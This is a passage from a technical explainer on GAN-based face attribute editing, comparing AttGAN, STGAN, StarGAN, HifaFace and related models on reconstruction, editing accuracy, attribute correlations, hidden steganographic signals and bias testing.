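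This makes one decision by Lample and colleagues look doubtful. They wrote that they should also have tested whether edits preserved the person's identity, but they left out that test, partly because their model reconstructed unedited photographs so accurately. That accuracy is evidence about composition, and identity can still change during an edit.

### AttGAN's three losses

Zhenliang He and colleagues developed AttGAN independently of StarGAN and released it five days later. They thought the constraint in Fader Networks, which removes attribute information from the code, was excessive. Attributes are part of how a face looks, so removing them loses information the decoder needs. AttGAN leaves the code unconstrained and instead checks whether the finished image has the requested attributes.

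Its encoder shrinks a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels to a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 1,024 numbers at each. The decoder receives this code together with the target label. StarGAN's generator receives the label along with the photograph, but AttGAN's encoder never receives it, so the same code has to serve for every possible edit. In the notation used for StarGAN, the encoder and decoder minimise

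$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{edit} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{self}$$

A third weight, of 1, applies when the classifier learns from real photographs. He and colleagues chose the weights to bring the losses to the same order of magnitude, so the 100 doesn't mean that copying matters a hundred times as much as realism.

The self-reconstruction loss applies only to unedited copies, so it's not obvious why AttGAN should preserve a face while editing it. Zhenliang He and colleagues' explanation is that the same network learns to copy and edit the same kind of picture at the same time, so its ability to preserve details carries over from copying to editing. This is plausible, but it also suggests why edits can be weak, since the tendency to copy black hair may carry over too.

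To find out what each loss contributes, He and colleagues trained versions of AttGAN with different combinations:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| All three losses | Requested attribute appears and the face stays the same |
| No classification loss | The model returns the input |
| No self-reconstruction loss | Attribute is correct, but identity changes a lot and artefacts appear |
| No adversarial loss | The model returns nearly the input, with some noise |
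| Self-reconstruction loss and the Fader Networks constraint | Only glasses, gender and mouth edits work, and not well |
| All three losses and the Fader Networks constraint | Attribute is correct, but noses and mouths change shape |

The result without the adversarial loss is the strangest, because the classification loss still penalized the generator for failing to make the edit. He and colleagues suggest as a possible reason that the generator had learned to produce *adversarial examples*, images with faint patterns that make a classifier give the wrong answer. A little noise that makes the classifier label the hair blond barely affects reconstruction, while repainting the hair is harder to reconcile with copying the input. The adversarial loss discourages this shortcut because the discriminator can learn to detect such noise. They judged all six versions by sample images, without scores.

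They did score finished edits when they compared AttGAN with other models. Besides attribute accuracy, they measured how often an edit changed the *other* attributes, which they called the preservation error. Unlike PSNR on copies, this measures the effects of an edit. AttGAN and StarGAN were about equally accurate, and AttGAN's preservation error was slightly higher, although He and colleagues found its images more natural. So AttGAN's self-reconstruction loss didn't lead to better results on this measure than StarGAN's cycle-consistency loss. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show which loss is better in general.

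AttGAN trains only on labels of 0 and 1, but it can also make partial edits when given a value in between, such as 0.5. It has trouble with edits that need large changes, such as making a person with a full head of hair bald.

### More skip connections, weaker edits

The AttGAN model that He and colleagues released has one skip connection, which carries some of the detail that the 4-by-4 grid loses. Liu and colleagues compared it with versions that had no skip connections, two skip connections, or one at every level. They measured how well each version reconstructed its input when no change was requested. The last column converts their PSNR values to pixel errors.

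| Skip connections in AttGAN | PSNR | SSIM | Typical pixel error (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.68 dB | 0.758 | 18.7 |
| One | 24.07 dB | 0.841 | 16.0 |
| Two | 26.13 dB | 0.897 | 12.6 |
| At every level | 29.66 dB | 0.929 | 8.4 |

The pixel error fell by more than half, but attribute accuracy also fell. The first skip connection lowered it only slightly for most attributes, but further ones noticeably weakened the edits. This is the clearest evidence for the trade-off because the four models differed only in their skip connections.

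Liu and colleagues blame the way a skip connection joins the encoder's features directly to the decoder's. The early layers of the encoder hold a detailed record of the photograph, including the edges and colours of individual strands of black hair. The encoder doesn't receive the user's instruction to make the hair blond, so it passes on this record unchanged. The decoder then has to combine that coarse instruction with a sharp picture of black hair.

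Training makes it harder for the decoder to discard that picture, because the best way to copy a photograph is to pass through the most detailed features available. The decoder uses the same weights during an edit, when those features are right for the woman's eyes and the background but wrong for her hair. A decoder without skip connections has to redraw everything, so it draws her eyes less accurately but has no detailed black hair to remove. Baldness is especially hard because the decoder has to discard the copied hair and invent a scalp that the photograph doesn't show.

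Skip connections helped in pix2pix because the input and output share most of their edges. An edited portrait also shares most of its edges with the original, but the edges that differ tend to be in the areas the user wants to change.

### STGAN: copying selectively

STGAN keeps AttGAN's weights of 100 for self-reconstruction and 10 for classification. Liu and colleagues changed the request given to the generator and how details pass from the encoder to the decoder.

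The first change is the *difference vector*, the target label minus the source label. With StarGAN's five attributes in the order black hair, blond hair, brown hair, male, young, the request to make the young black-haired woman blond becomes

$$(0,1,0,0,1) - (1,0,0,0,1) = (-1,1,0,0,0)$$

Each entry in the difference vector specifies whether the generator should remove an attribute, add it or leave it alone. A full target label can't distinguish "make this hair blond" from "this hair is already blond". Liu and colleagues found that AttGAN and StarGAN sometimes made blond hair even blonder when the label hadn't changed, and altered the length of a woman's hair because the label still marked her as female. In a difference vector, the entries for her gender and age are zero. Users also name only what they want to change, so they no longer have to describe the whole face correctly.

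Liu and colleagues also gave the difference vector to AttGAN and StarGAN. This generally improved the attribute accuracy of both models, but their image quality was still poor, because a better attribute input doesn't recover the detail lost when an image is compressed into a code.

For that, STGAN has *selective transfer units* in place of plain skip connections. Liu and colleagues adapted them from the gated recurrent unit, a component of networks for processing sequences such as sentences, in which adjustable gates control how much memory passes from one word to the next. In STGAN, the information passes from the deepest layers outwards instead of from word to word. Each unit has two inputs: the encoder's features f from its own layer, and a state s from the layer below, which the unit has already combined with the difference vector and enlarged to the size of f. It then computes

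$$r = \sigma(W_r * [f,s]) \qquad z = \sigma(W_z * [f,s])$$

$$\hat{f} = \tanh(W_h * [f,\; r \circ s]) \qquad f_{out} = (1-z)\circ s + z \circ \hat{f}$$

The W's are learned weights, the star is a convolution, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and the small circle multiplies two grids entry by entry. In words:

1. The reset gate r sets how much of the deeper state to keep. The part it keeps also becomes the state for the next unit.
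2. The unit uses that part to rework the photograph's features, which gives f̂.
3. The update gate z mixes the two sources. Where z is near 1, the decoder receives mostly reworked detail from the photograph. Where z is near 0, it receives mostly the deeper state, which contains the request.

The gates have a separate value for every position and channel, so a unit can, in principle, pass on the woman's eyes and the background while replacing the features of her hair. A plain skip connection passes on all features regardless of the requested edit.

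Liu and colleagues compared the models' reconstructions, again with no change requested:

| Model | PSNR | SSIM | Typical pixel error (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcGAN | 15.28 dB | 0.430 | 43.9 |
| StarGAN | 22.80 dB | 0.819 | 18.5 |
| AttGAN | 24.07 dB | 0.841 | 16.0 |
| Fader Networks | 30.62 dB | 0.908 | 7.5 |
| STGAN | 31.67 dB | 0.948 | 6.7 |

Fader Networks came close to STGAN but used a separate model for each attribute, while STGAN handled 13 attributes in one. STGAN also had much higher attribute accuracy than the other models, with gains of about 20% for baldness, black hair, brown hair and bushy eyebrows. When Liu and colleagues replaced the transfer units with ordinary convolutions that also received the difference vector, accuracy dropped significantly, so the gates themselves seem to improve accuracy.

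In a user study, participants saw a photograph and three edited versions, and chose the best one based on the success of the edit, image quality and preservation of the person. As in StarGAN's user study, a single vote covered all the criteria. Each of the 11 tasks had 50 participants, who answered 50 questions each. STGAN won all 11 tasks, with about 62% of the votes on average, against 19% each for AttGAN and StarGAN. Its share ranged from 48% for adding or removing a fringe to 76% for baldness, the kind of edit that plain copying obstructs most.

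### Was the trade-off removed or moved?

STGAN copied more accurately than the AttGAN version with skip connections at every level, and it edited more accurately than the released AttGAN. So the trade-off in the AttGAN experiment was at least partly due to plain skip connections, and a generator can improve at both tasks if it can select what to copy.

STGAN still has to balance reconstruction against control, but its gates learn that balance for each attribute and each part of the picture, instead of having it fixed by the network's connections. If a gate lets through too much detail, traces of black hair remain, and if it lets through too little, the network redraws parts of the face. The gates learn from the same weighted sum of losses as AttGAN, so a much higher weight on self-reconstruction would probably still weaken the edits.

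The reconstruction score may also favor STGAN. When no change is requested, its difference vector is all zeros, and the correct output is always a copy of the input. STGAN can therefore learn copying almost as a separate skill. AttGAN and StarGAN receive an ordinary label instead, and would have to detect that it matches the photograph. STGAN does copy better than AttGAN, by 7.6 decibels, but this lead could overstate how much better it preserves a face while changing the hair.

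Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of this research, but the tension between reconstruction and control remains. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) add noise to a photograph, then remove it step by step while steering towards a new attribute. At each step, their model, C-VCE, computes a mask of the regions that matter for that attribute. It applies the edit inside the mask and pulls the rest of the picture back towards the original. The mask works much like STGAN's update gate, but it has a hard boundary instead of mixing gradually.

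They compared C-VCE with an earlier diffusion method, L-DVCE, at adding smiles, and measured pixel error on the edited pictures themselves. C-VCE's error was 31% lower (0.0156 against 0.0227), but its edits succeeded slightly less often (97.9% against 99.8%). Over a range of settings, C-VCE had less error at any given success rate. With both methods, though, stronger edits increased the error, and pushing L-DVCE towards complete success more than doubled its FID-type score, on which lower means more realistic. Pixel error was also an unreliable guide to identity. A face-recognition network scored C-VCE at 94.5% for preserving identity and L-DVCE at 95.1%, although C-VCE had changed the pixels less.

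### Attributes that travel together

An editor can also change the requested attribute successfully and change others along with it. The earlier method that turned men into women when it added blond hair, VAE/GAN, is the simplest case. If hair colour and gender make separate contributions to a face's code, the average difference that VAE/GAN adds for blond hair is roughly

$$v = v_{blond} + (p_1 - p_0)\,v_{female}$$

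Here p₁ is the share of women among the blond faces, p₀ is their share among the others, and $v_{female}$ is the average step from a male face to a female one. Suppose women make up 90% of the blond faces and 50% of the rest. The vector for blond hair then includes 40% of the step from male to female. Long hair and make-up are also more common among the blond faces, so they add their own terms. Together, these terms can easily make a man's face look female.

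The unwanted term disappears if both groups have the same share of women, because p₁ − p₀ is then zero. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes a version of this remedy for testing a smile classifier. Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA, so the method balances smiling faces across the two groups before it computes the direction for an attribute such as heavy make-up. Otherwise the make-up edit could add a smile, and the classifier would seem to respond to make-up when it was responding to the smile.

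AttGAN handles correlations between attributes through its classification loss, which covers the whole label. If the target is a blond man and the output looks female, the "male" entry adds a penalty. He and colleagues found that AttGAN could give women moustaches and keep them recognisably female, although its training photographs contained few or no such women. CycleGAN turned the same women into men, as one would expect, since its discriminator for moustaches compares the output with photographs that show almost only men.

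This protection covers only the listed attributes. AttGAN's 13 attributes don't include make-up or hair length, so a change in either adds no penalty of its own. The classifier also learns from the same unbalanced photographs, so it may treat a masculine jaw as evidence of a moustache.

Newer models have similar problems. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that ACE, a diffusion-based method, gave some women dark patches on the chin when it made them look older. Age and beards are correlated among the men in CelebA, and ACE applied part of that pattern to women.

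Oueslati and colleagues deliberately tested this problem by requesting beards on women. According to a classifier, L-DVCE succeeded 75% of the time, but it appeared to paste facial hair onto the faces, with visible artefacts. C-VCE succeeded 1.3% of the time. The researchers present C-VCE's behaviour as respect for the correlations in the data, which is reasonable if the aim is to produce typical faces, but it fails a user who wants a picture of a bearded woman. C-VCE still changed the pictures, with a pixel error of 0.0182, slightly higher than for its successful smile edits.

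Part of the trouble in diffusion models comes from how they follow requests. They commonly use *guidance*, which compares the model's prediction with and without the label and exaggerates the difference. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, observe that a single guidance weight applies to the entire label. Turning it up to get a stronger smile also strengthens "young" and "female", even though those entries haven't changed. This is very close to StarGAN and AttGAN making blond hair blonder. Their remedy gives each group of attributes its own weight:

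$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + \sum_m w_m\,(\epsilon_m - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Here $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the model's noise prediction without any label, and $\epsilon_m$ is its prediction when it receives only group m. Giving the requested attributes a high weight and the rest a lower one strengthens the edit without exaggerating everything else. Xia and colleagues report fewer unwanted changes and better reversibility on photographs and medical images.

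Editing one attribute should sometimes change others. Making a man forty years older should probably thin his hair, but dyeing his hair shouldn't affect his age. Xia and colleagues handle this with a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others, and try to preserve only the attributes that the edit shouldn't affect. Their method doesn't learn the graph from the photographs, so somebody has to supply it.

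### Edited faces as tests of classifiers

Unwanted changes matter a great deal when researchers use edited faces to test other software. For example, they can check whether a gender classifier relies on hair colour by changing the hair colour in a photograph and seeing whether the classifier's output changes. This controlled experiment works only if nothing else in the photograph changes.

AttGAN became a common tool for these tests. *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019) used it to find attributes, other than age itself, that led an age classifier to label a face as older, and traced the results to imbalances in CelebA. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) applied a related method to an attractiveness classifier. Pale skin pushed the classifier most strongly towards "attractive", and baldness towards "unattractive". Simpler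 image transformations had failed to reveal the skin-colour bias.

In *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022) automatically searched AttGAN's attributes for edits that would make a gender classifier mistake a man for a woman. In the actor's photograph they examined, the edits that changed the classifier's output most gave him long blond hair, and others added glasses or a smile. Most people in CelebA with this combination of features are women, so the researchers concluded that the edits had exposed a bias in the data.

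That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't show which feature the classifier relied on. Hair length isn't one of AttGAN's standard attributes, so the long hair must have been a side effect of some other change. The classifier may have responded to the hair's length, its colour or a softer jaw that appeared with them. AttGAN was also trained on CelebA, so it shared the bias it was supposed to detect.

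Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, made such tests more systematic. Their method adjusts a photograph's pixels and AttGAN's attribute values step by step to increase the error of the model being tested. It then averages the change in each attribute value across thousands of photographs. A gender classifier was most sensitive to lipstick and beards, and software for locating points on a face was most sensitive to moustaches and glasses. However, these averages measure changes in the values given to AttGAN, not changes in the picture. If a higher lipstick value also makes the face more feminine in other ways, the method attributes the effects of all those changes to lipstick.

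Their results also show why reconstruction matters for testing. Luo and colleagues passed photographs through AttGAN without any edit and checked how often the classifier under test gave a wrong answer:

| Classifier | Errors after copying only | Errors after changing attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.02% | 32.67% |
| Age | 0.15% | 90.90% |
| Sideburns | 3.32% | 67.97% |
| Goatee | 3.49% | 83.59% |

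Copying causes few of the errors here, but copying errors could look like bias in a test for a difference of two or three points between groups of people. An editing model for such tests therefore needs accurate reconstruction as well as strong control.

Edited faces can also improve a classifier. Luo and colleagues trained one to detect glasses, using a training set in which only 1% of the people wore them. Adding 30,000 of their altered images raised its accuracy on a balanced test from 90.2% to 94.3%. Unwanted changes matter less here because the images only have to add useful variety.

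Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) made the most careful attempt to keep correlated changes out of a test, in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They used StyleGAN2, a generator of synthetic faces, and found a direction in its latent space for each attribute. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They corrected this by making each direction perpendicular to the directions that predicted the other attributes. A step along the new hair-length direction then leaves the predicted gender unchanged, at least when the prediction is linear.

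They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. To check the results, they had five people rate each attribute of every image, and used these ratings in place of the intended labels. If an image was meant to show a woman but the raters saw a man, it counted as a man. After removing faces that looked fake or ambiguous, they had 5,713 images.

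Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers, which made the most errors on darker-skinned women when tested on photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia. On the matched synthetic faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but the classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair. The parliamentary photographs included almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair, so a difference due to hair length could look like one due to skin tone.

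The higher error rate for darker-skinned women in the real photographs remains, but this result bears on its cause, and so on whether adding more photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data would fix it. It doesn't rule out bias in the commercial systems that had shown the same pattern on such photographs, because Balakrishnan and colleagues tested only their own classifiers. Even with half a million ratings, they could adjust only for attributes that had been rated, and they noticed afterwards that earrings, which hadn't been, might also have influenced the classifiers.

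## How the cycle loss taught models to hide the original image

The cycle-consistency loss should keep a face intact, because the generator has to recover the original photograph from the edited one. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* that StarGAN could meet this requirement without keeping the face intact. When they used it to add glasses to a photograph of a face with wrinkles and moles, it added the glasses but removed the wrinkles and moles. When they then used it to remove the glasses from that output, nearly all the wrinkles and moles returned.

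StarGAN's generator doesn't store earlier photographs. On the second pass it received only the smooth-skinned picture and a label, and neither visibly showed where the person's moles were. The smooth picture must therefore have contained their locations in a form that people can't see. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture is called *steganography*.

This also rules out the loss of fine details inside the generator, which has no skip connections, as the cause of the smooth skin. The details that came back had passed through the generator twice, so it had the information but didn't draw it. Its middle stage has room for the details, with 262,144 numbers for a photograph that consists of 49,152.

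### A photograph inside a map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, had found the same behaviour in CycleGAN two weeks after StarGAN appeared. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, yet the photograph CycleGAN rebuilt from the map had the same pattern of dots. Nearly every aerial photograph they tried gave a similar result.

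Raising the local contrast of a generated map revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked blank. A real map had no such texture. Adding random noise to a generated map before translating it back changed the rebuilt photograph, and noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed it almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had much less effect. So most of the information used to rebuild the photograph was in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels rather than in the visible map.

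Chu and colleagues also pasted a tree into a grass field, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. Adding both changes to the original map gave a photograph with both trees. But adding one of these changes to the map of a different place didn't reliably produce a tree, so the code depends on the picture around it.

Their last experiment connects the hidden signal to adversarial examples. They chose a target photograph x* and an unrelated map y, then adjusted the map until CycleGAN's return generator F turned it into the target. An invisible change was enough for virtually any starting map. The attack and the cycle-consistency loss have nearly the same form:

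$$\min_{y}\|F(y)-x^*\| \qquad\qquad \min_{G,F}\|F(G(x))-x\|$$

CycleGAN's training and an adversarial attack both look for an image that makes F output a particular photograph. An ordinary attack leaves the network fixed, but CycleGAN's training adjusts G to write the signal and F to respond to it. As training went on, Chu and colleagues could make F output a chosen photograph with smaller and smaller changes to its input, so F was becoming more sensitive. People who perturb their photographs to obstruct editing exploit a similar weakness.

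### Why training rewards hiding

StarGAN's losses lead to hiding in a few steps:

1. The generator adds glasses and smooths the skin. The discriminator doesn't receive the original photograph, so it accepts smooth skin as long as the face looks real.
2. The classification loss covers only the listed attributes, and moles aren't among them.
3. The cycle-consistency loss does penalise the missing moles, but only after the round trip. If the edited picture contains no trace of them, the generator can only guess where they were.
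4. Suppose the edited picture happens to contain faint variations that depend on the moles. Amplifying these on the second pass lowers the penalty. Training therefore strengthens both the variations and the generator's response to them.
5. Nothing opposes this while the variations are too faint for the discriminator to detect.

In a hypothetical case where hiding the original image reduces the round-trip error from 0.08 to 0.03, StarGAN's weight of 10 on that error means the total loss falls by about 0.50, since the other losses barely change. Very faint changes can also store a lot of information. Moving each of the photograph's 49,152 values up or down by one brightness level could encode about six kilobytes, roughly the size of a small JPEG.

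Drawing the moles visibly would lower the loss just as much, so it isn't obvious why the generator hides them. Chu and colleagues explain the hiding in maps by the fact that a photograph contains more information than a map. Many photographs fit the same map, so the model can't reconstruct the original accurately unless the map contains extra information.

This can't be the whole explanation. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another while keeping the background, lighting and actions the same. They still found hidden information, even though each picture had exactly one correct counterpart.

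Gao and colleagues suggest that the generator hides information in faces because it has difficulty drawing rich detail. Another likely reason is that the edit itself requires some hiding. To restore a woman's black hair exactly after turning it blond, the generator needs the original shade and highlights, which blond hair can't visibly show. Once the generator has learned to hide these details, it can hide moles in the same way.

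*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the CycleGAN case as one where the generator met the cycle requirement without learning what the intended translation required, such as which pixels represent a building.

### Why the next edit fails

The hidden signal also causes trouble when someone edits a picture twice. Sanchez and Valstar (2018), in *Triple consistency loss for pairing distributions in GAN-based face synthesis*, used the released StarGAN model to give people black hair, then used it again to try to make the hair blond. The model returned the original photographs with slight changes in contrast. Other second edits failed in the same way.

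StarGAN's training procedure makes this failure likely. Edited pictures go back into the generator only with the original label, so the correct output is always the original photograph. The generator can therefore learn to ignore the label and decode the hidden signal whenever an image contains one.

Sanchez and Valstar added a loss for exactly this case:

$$\mathcal{L}_{triple}=\|G(G(x,c_1),c_2)-G(x,c_2)\|^2$$

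Here c₁ and c₂ are two different target labels. Making the hair black and then blond should give the same picture as making it blond directly, so the generator is now penalized if it returns the original.

In *A recurrent cycle consistency loss for progressive face-to-face synthesis* (2020), they retrained StarGAN with this loss under otherwise identical conditions. They computed FID against the original test photographs, both for direct edits and for a chain in which each edit started from the previous result:

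| Edit, in chain order | StarGAN, direct | With new loss, direct | StarGAN, chained | With new loss, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 21.4 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 20.7 |
| Blond hair | 28.6 | 25.6 | 21.0 | 27.3 |
| Brown hair | 21.6 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| Gender | 22.0 | 18.0 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Age | 22.8 | 16.2 | 39.2 | 35.6 |

The new loss improved all five direct edits, even though its purpose was to fix chained ones. In the chained blond edit, the original StarGAN had a better FID (21.0 against 27.3) because the edit failed. It returned images close to the original photographs, and that similarity lowers FID.

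### Two edits that change nothing

Chu and colleagues suggested that the hidden information might be visible directly in the generated image. A more direct test would subtract the correct edited picture from the actual one, but no such picture exists for faces. Gao and colleagues got around this with *null edits*, requests to change nothing, for which the correct output is the photograph itself. They ran two in a row:

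$$\bar{y}=G(x,0) \qquad \bar{x}=G(\bar{y},0) \qquad h=\bar{y}-\bar{x}$$

The 0 is an all-zero difference vector or, for StarGAN, the photograph's own label. The first output, ȳ, clearly differed from the photograph in the hair and wrinkles, while the second, x̄, matched it almost perfectly. A generator that had lost these details in ȳ couldn't have restored them in x̄.

Gao and colleagues call h the hidden information, though h mostly shows the details that the signal restores, because the signal itself is too faint to see.

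They score models by the size of h, which they call the *self-reconstruction error*. Despite its name, it compares the two outputs with each other, not with the photograph. A generator that returned the same blurred face both times would get a perfect score of zero. A low error is therefore good evidence of faithful copying only if the first output also resembles the photograph.

Gao and colleagues computed the error differently for some models. InterFaceGAN, for example, edits a face through the internal code of a ready-made face generator, so it first needs a code that reproduces the photograph. For these models, they measured the distance between the photograph and its reproduction. InterFaceGAN's error of 0.163 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.021 of HifaFace, Gao and colleagues' own editor.

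### Trying to destroy the signal

Faint noise ruins the hidden signal, so Bashkirova and colleagues tried to make hiding useless by adding noise to each translated image during training, before the model translated it back. They also tried a *guess discriminator*, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the reconstruction.

One test used video game scenes and their label maps. The original CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet rebuilt the car perfectly from that map. To measure how much a model relied on hidden information, Bashkirova and colleagues replaced every colour on the generated map with the nearest official label colour, which wipes out faint signals. They then recorded how much the rebuilt image got worse.

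| Method | Increase in error, game scenes | Increase in error, aerial photographs | Label accuracy, game scenes | Label accuracy, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 23.7% | 24.1% |

The aerial test with noise is the cleanest comparison because it kept CycleGAN's loss weights, while the other tests of the two remedies on these datasets also lowered them. In the aerial test, noise cut the reliance on hidden information by almost half, but accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, so hiding was probably not the main reason for the wrong labels. *StegoGAN* (2024) instead used steganography to translate between domains that don't match one to one.

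Gao and colleagues had less success with faces. Before the generator converted the edited picture back, they flipped it, added noise, changed its colours, or rotated, shifted and scaled it. The generator still hid information despite most of these changes, presumably because the hidden information can survive a flip or a rotation. Noise reduced the hiding somewhat, but the pictures lacked fine detail. The self-reconstruction error ranged from 0.059 with colour changes to 0.122 with noise. Noise gave the highest error even though it reduced the hiding, which is another sign that this error doesn't measure hiding alone.

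It makes sense that the results differ for maps and faces, since a map shouldn't show the dots on a roof but an edited face should keep its moles. Destroying the hidden copy is therefore enough for maps, but it doesn't teach the generator to draw moles. The noise may also obscure moles that the generator does draw.

### A separate route for fine detail

HifaFace instead gives the decoder the fine detail directly, so that the generator has less need to hide it. It separates this detail from the rest with the Haar wavelet transform, which turns each block of four pixels into one overall value and three differences. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the formulas are

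$$LL=\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d) \qquad LH=\tfrac{1}{2}(-a+b-c+d)$$

$$HL=\tfrac{1}{2}(-a-b+c+d) \qquad HH=\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b-c+d)$$

In a two-by-two patch of skin, suppose three pixels have brightness 200 and the bottom-right pixel, at the edge of a mole, has brightness 120. LL is 360, twice the average brightness, and the three differences are all −40. These four numbers determine the pixels exactly. If LL is set to zero, the reverse transform gives 20, 20, 20 and −60, which preserves the mole as a dark spot but loses the skin tone.

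This is useful for changing hair colour because the differences contain the edges of individual strands, while most of the black is in LL. HifaFace applies the transform to the encoder's features instead of the pixels, so the separation is less clean than in this example. It drops LL and passes the three differences to the decoder at three levels. A second discriminator receives only the fine detail of real and edited pictures and penalises the generator for unrealistically smooth skin.

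Gao and colleagues tested these parts by removing or replacing them:

| Version of HifaFace | Attribute accuracy | FID | Self-reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.5% | 4.04 | 0.021 |
| Wavelet connections with LL included | 97.4% | 4.18 | 0.022 |
| Wavelet connections with LL only | 95.9% | 5.37 | 0.060 |
| No wavelet connections | 96.2% | 5.22 | 0.049 |
| Plain skip connections instead | 94.8% | 5.50 | 0.068 |
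| No fine-detail discriminator | 96.4% | 5.34 | 0.057 |

Both parts help, but the table doesn't quite support the reason for dropping LL, since including it made almost no difference. All four values together contain the same information as a plain skip connection, which did much worse. The most important factor may be that the decoder receives fine detail separately from overall colour, so it can learn to treat them differently.

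### HifaFace against earlier editors

Gao and colleagues compared HifaFace with STGAN and two other editors. *GANimation* (Pumarola, Agudo and colleagues, 2018) presents a model for facial expressions that takes the strength of individual muscle movements as its input. The model predicts new colours and a mask that sets how much of each original pixel to keep. *RelGAN* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) uses a difference vector, as STGAN does, but replaces the classifier with a discriminator that checks whether the change between two pictures matches the requested difference. It trains with both a cycle-consistency loss and a self-reconstruction loss, each with a weight of 10.

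| Model | Attribute accuracy | FID | Self-reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANimation | 64.7% | 15.72 | 0.145 |
| STGAN | 83.2% | 14.78 | 0.041 |
| RelGAN | 83.6% | 10.13 | 0.024 |
| HifaFace | 97.5% | 4.04 | 0.021 |

HifaFace leads on every measure, but the wavelets explain only part of its lead. Without wavelet connections, it still reached 96.2% accuracy and an FID of 5.22, far ahead of RelGAN. Other differences must account for most of that gap, such as HifaFace's additional training on 66,000 photographs labelled by a classifier.

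The accuracy figure also needs some caution, because Gao and colleagues describe only one attribute classifier, and they used it to train HifaFace. HifaFace's edits matched their labels more often than real test photographs did (92.8%), which can happen when a generator adapts to the classifier that scores it. GANimation's low score is less surprising, since its designers built it for expressions and the test included hair colour, glasses and age.

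The FID values are comparable only within the table. *SSCGAN* (Chu, Tai and colleagues, 2020), a paper on another face editor, used different test images and reported 4.78 for STGAN and 5.13 for RelGAN.

### Do exact copies weaken edits?

A simpler way to remove h would be to penalise any change in a null edit, as the self-reconstruction loss does. Gao and colleagues rejected this loss, writing that it harms the editor and leaves pictures unchanged when someone requests an edit. In their examples, STGAN, which gives the loss a weight of 100, kept the fine details but failed to produce the requested attributes. Liu and colleagues, however, found that STGAN edited more accurately than earlier models.

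Neither result shows whether the loss does harm, because neither team reported training the same model with and without it. AttGAN gives the loss the same weight as STGAN does, so STGAN's higher accuracy must come from other parts of its design. That accuracy shows that a better design can make up for any harm the loss does, but not that the loss is harmless. Gao and colleagues' examples don't prove that the loss is harmful either, since STGAN's weak edits could have other causes.

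SSCGAN is stronger evidence that a model can learn to copy faces and still make strong edits. It has a self-reconstruction loss with a weight of 20 and no cycle-consistency loss. It reached 94.2% accuracy on ten attributes, compared with 83.2% for STGAN and 70.2% for StarGAN in the same test.

Wu and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They trained RelGAN with different reconstruction losses and compared its null edits with the original photographs. The average error was 0.1116 with only the cycle-consistency loss, 0.0179 with only the self-reconstruction loss, and 0.0135 with both. With the cycle-consistency loss alone, RelGAN did hardly better than StarGAN, whose error was 0.1136. But they didn't report how accurately each version edited photographs, which is the point in dispute.

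A model that makes a perfect null edit may still hide details in other edits. RelGAN could copy a face exactly when the difference vector is zero and still hide the moles when it adds glasses, because its cycle-consistency loss still rewards hiding them. Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this possibility. RelGAN's self-reconstruction error was almost as low as HifaFace's, but its edited faces lost fine detail. STGAN and SSCGAN have no cycle-consistency loss, so their training has no comparable reward for hiding details.

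Attribute accuracy can't detect hiding either, because it is measured only on the first edit. A chain of different edits is a better test. Gao and colleagues edited a face to smile and then added glasses, and of the versions they compared, only the complete HifaFace did this well. They showed sample images without scores, and Liu and colleagues tested only single edits, so it is unclear whether HifaFace handles a second edit better than STGAN does.

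## StarGAN v2: from labels to styles

StarGAN makes only one blond version of a dark-haired woman, although blond hair can be short, curly, pale or streaked. *StarGAN v2* (Choi, Uh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the label with a *style code*, a vector that specifies one of many possible appearances within a domain.

"StarGAN v2" also reports that the original model could change an image too little. The model was trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, with male and female as the two domains. In the paper's example, it changed the input face only by applying make-up. The classification loss probably encouraged this, because make-up may be enough for a classifier to label a face female, and redrawing the hair would then do little to reduce the loss.

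### Four networks

StarGAN v2 consists of four networks:

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
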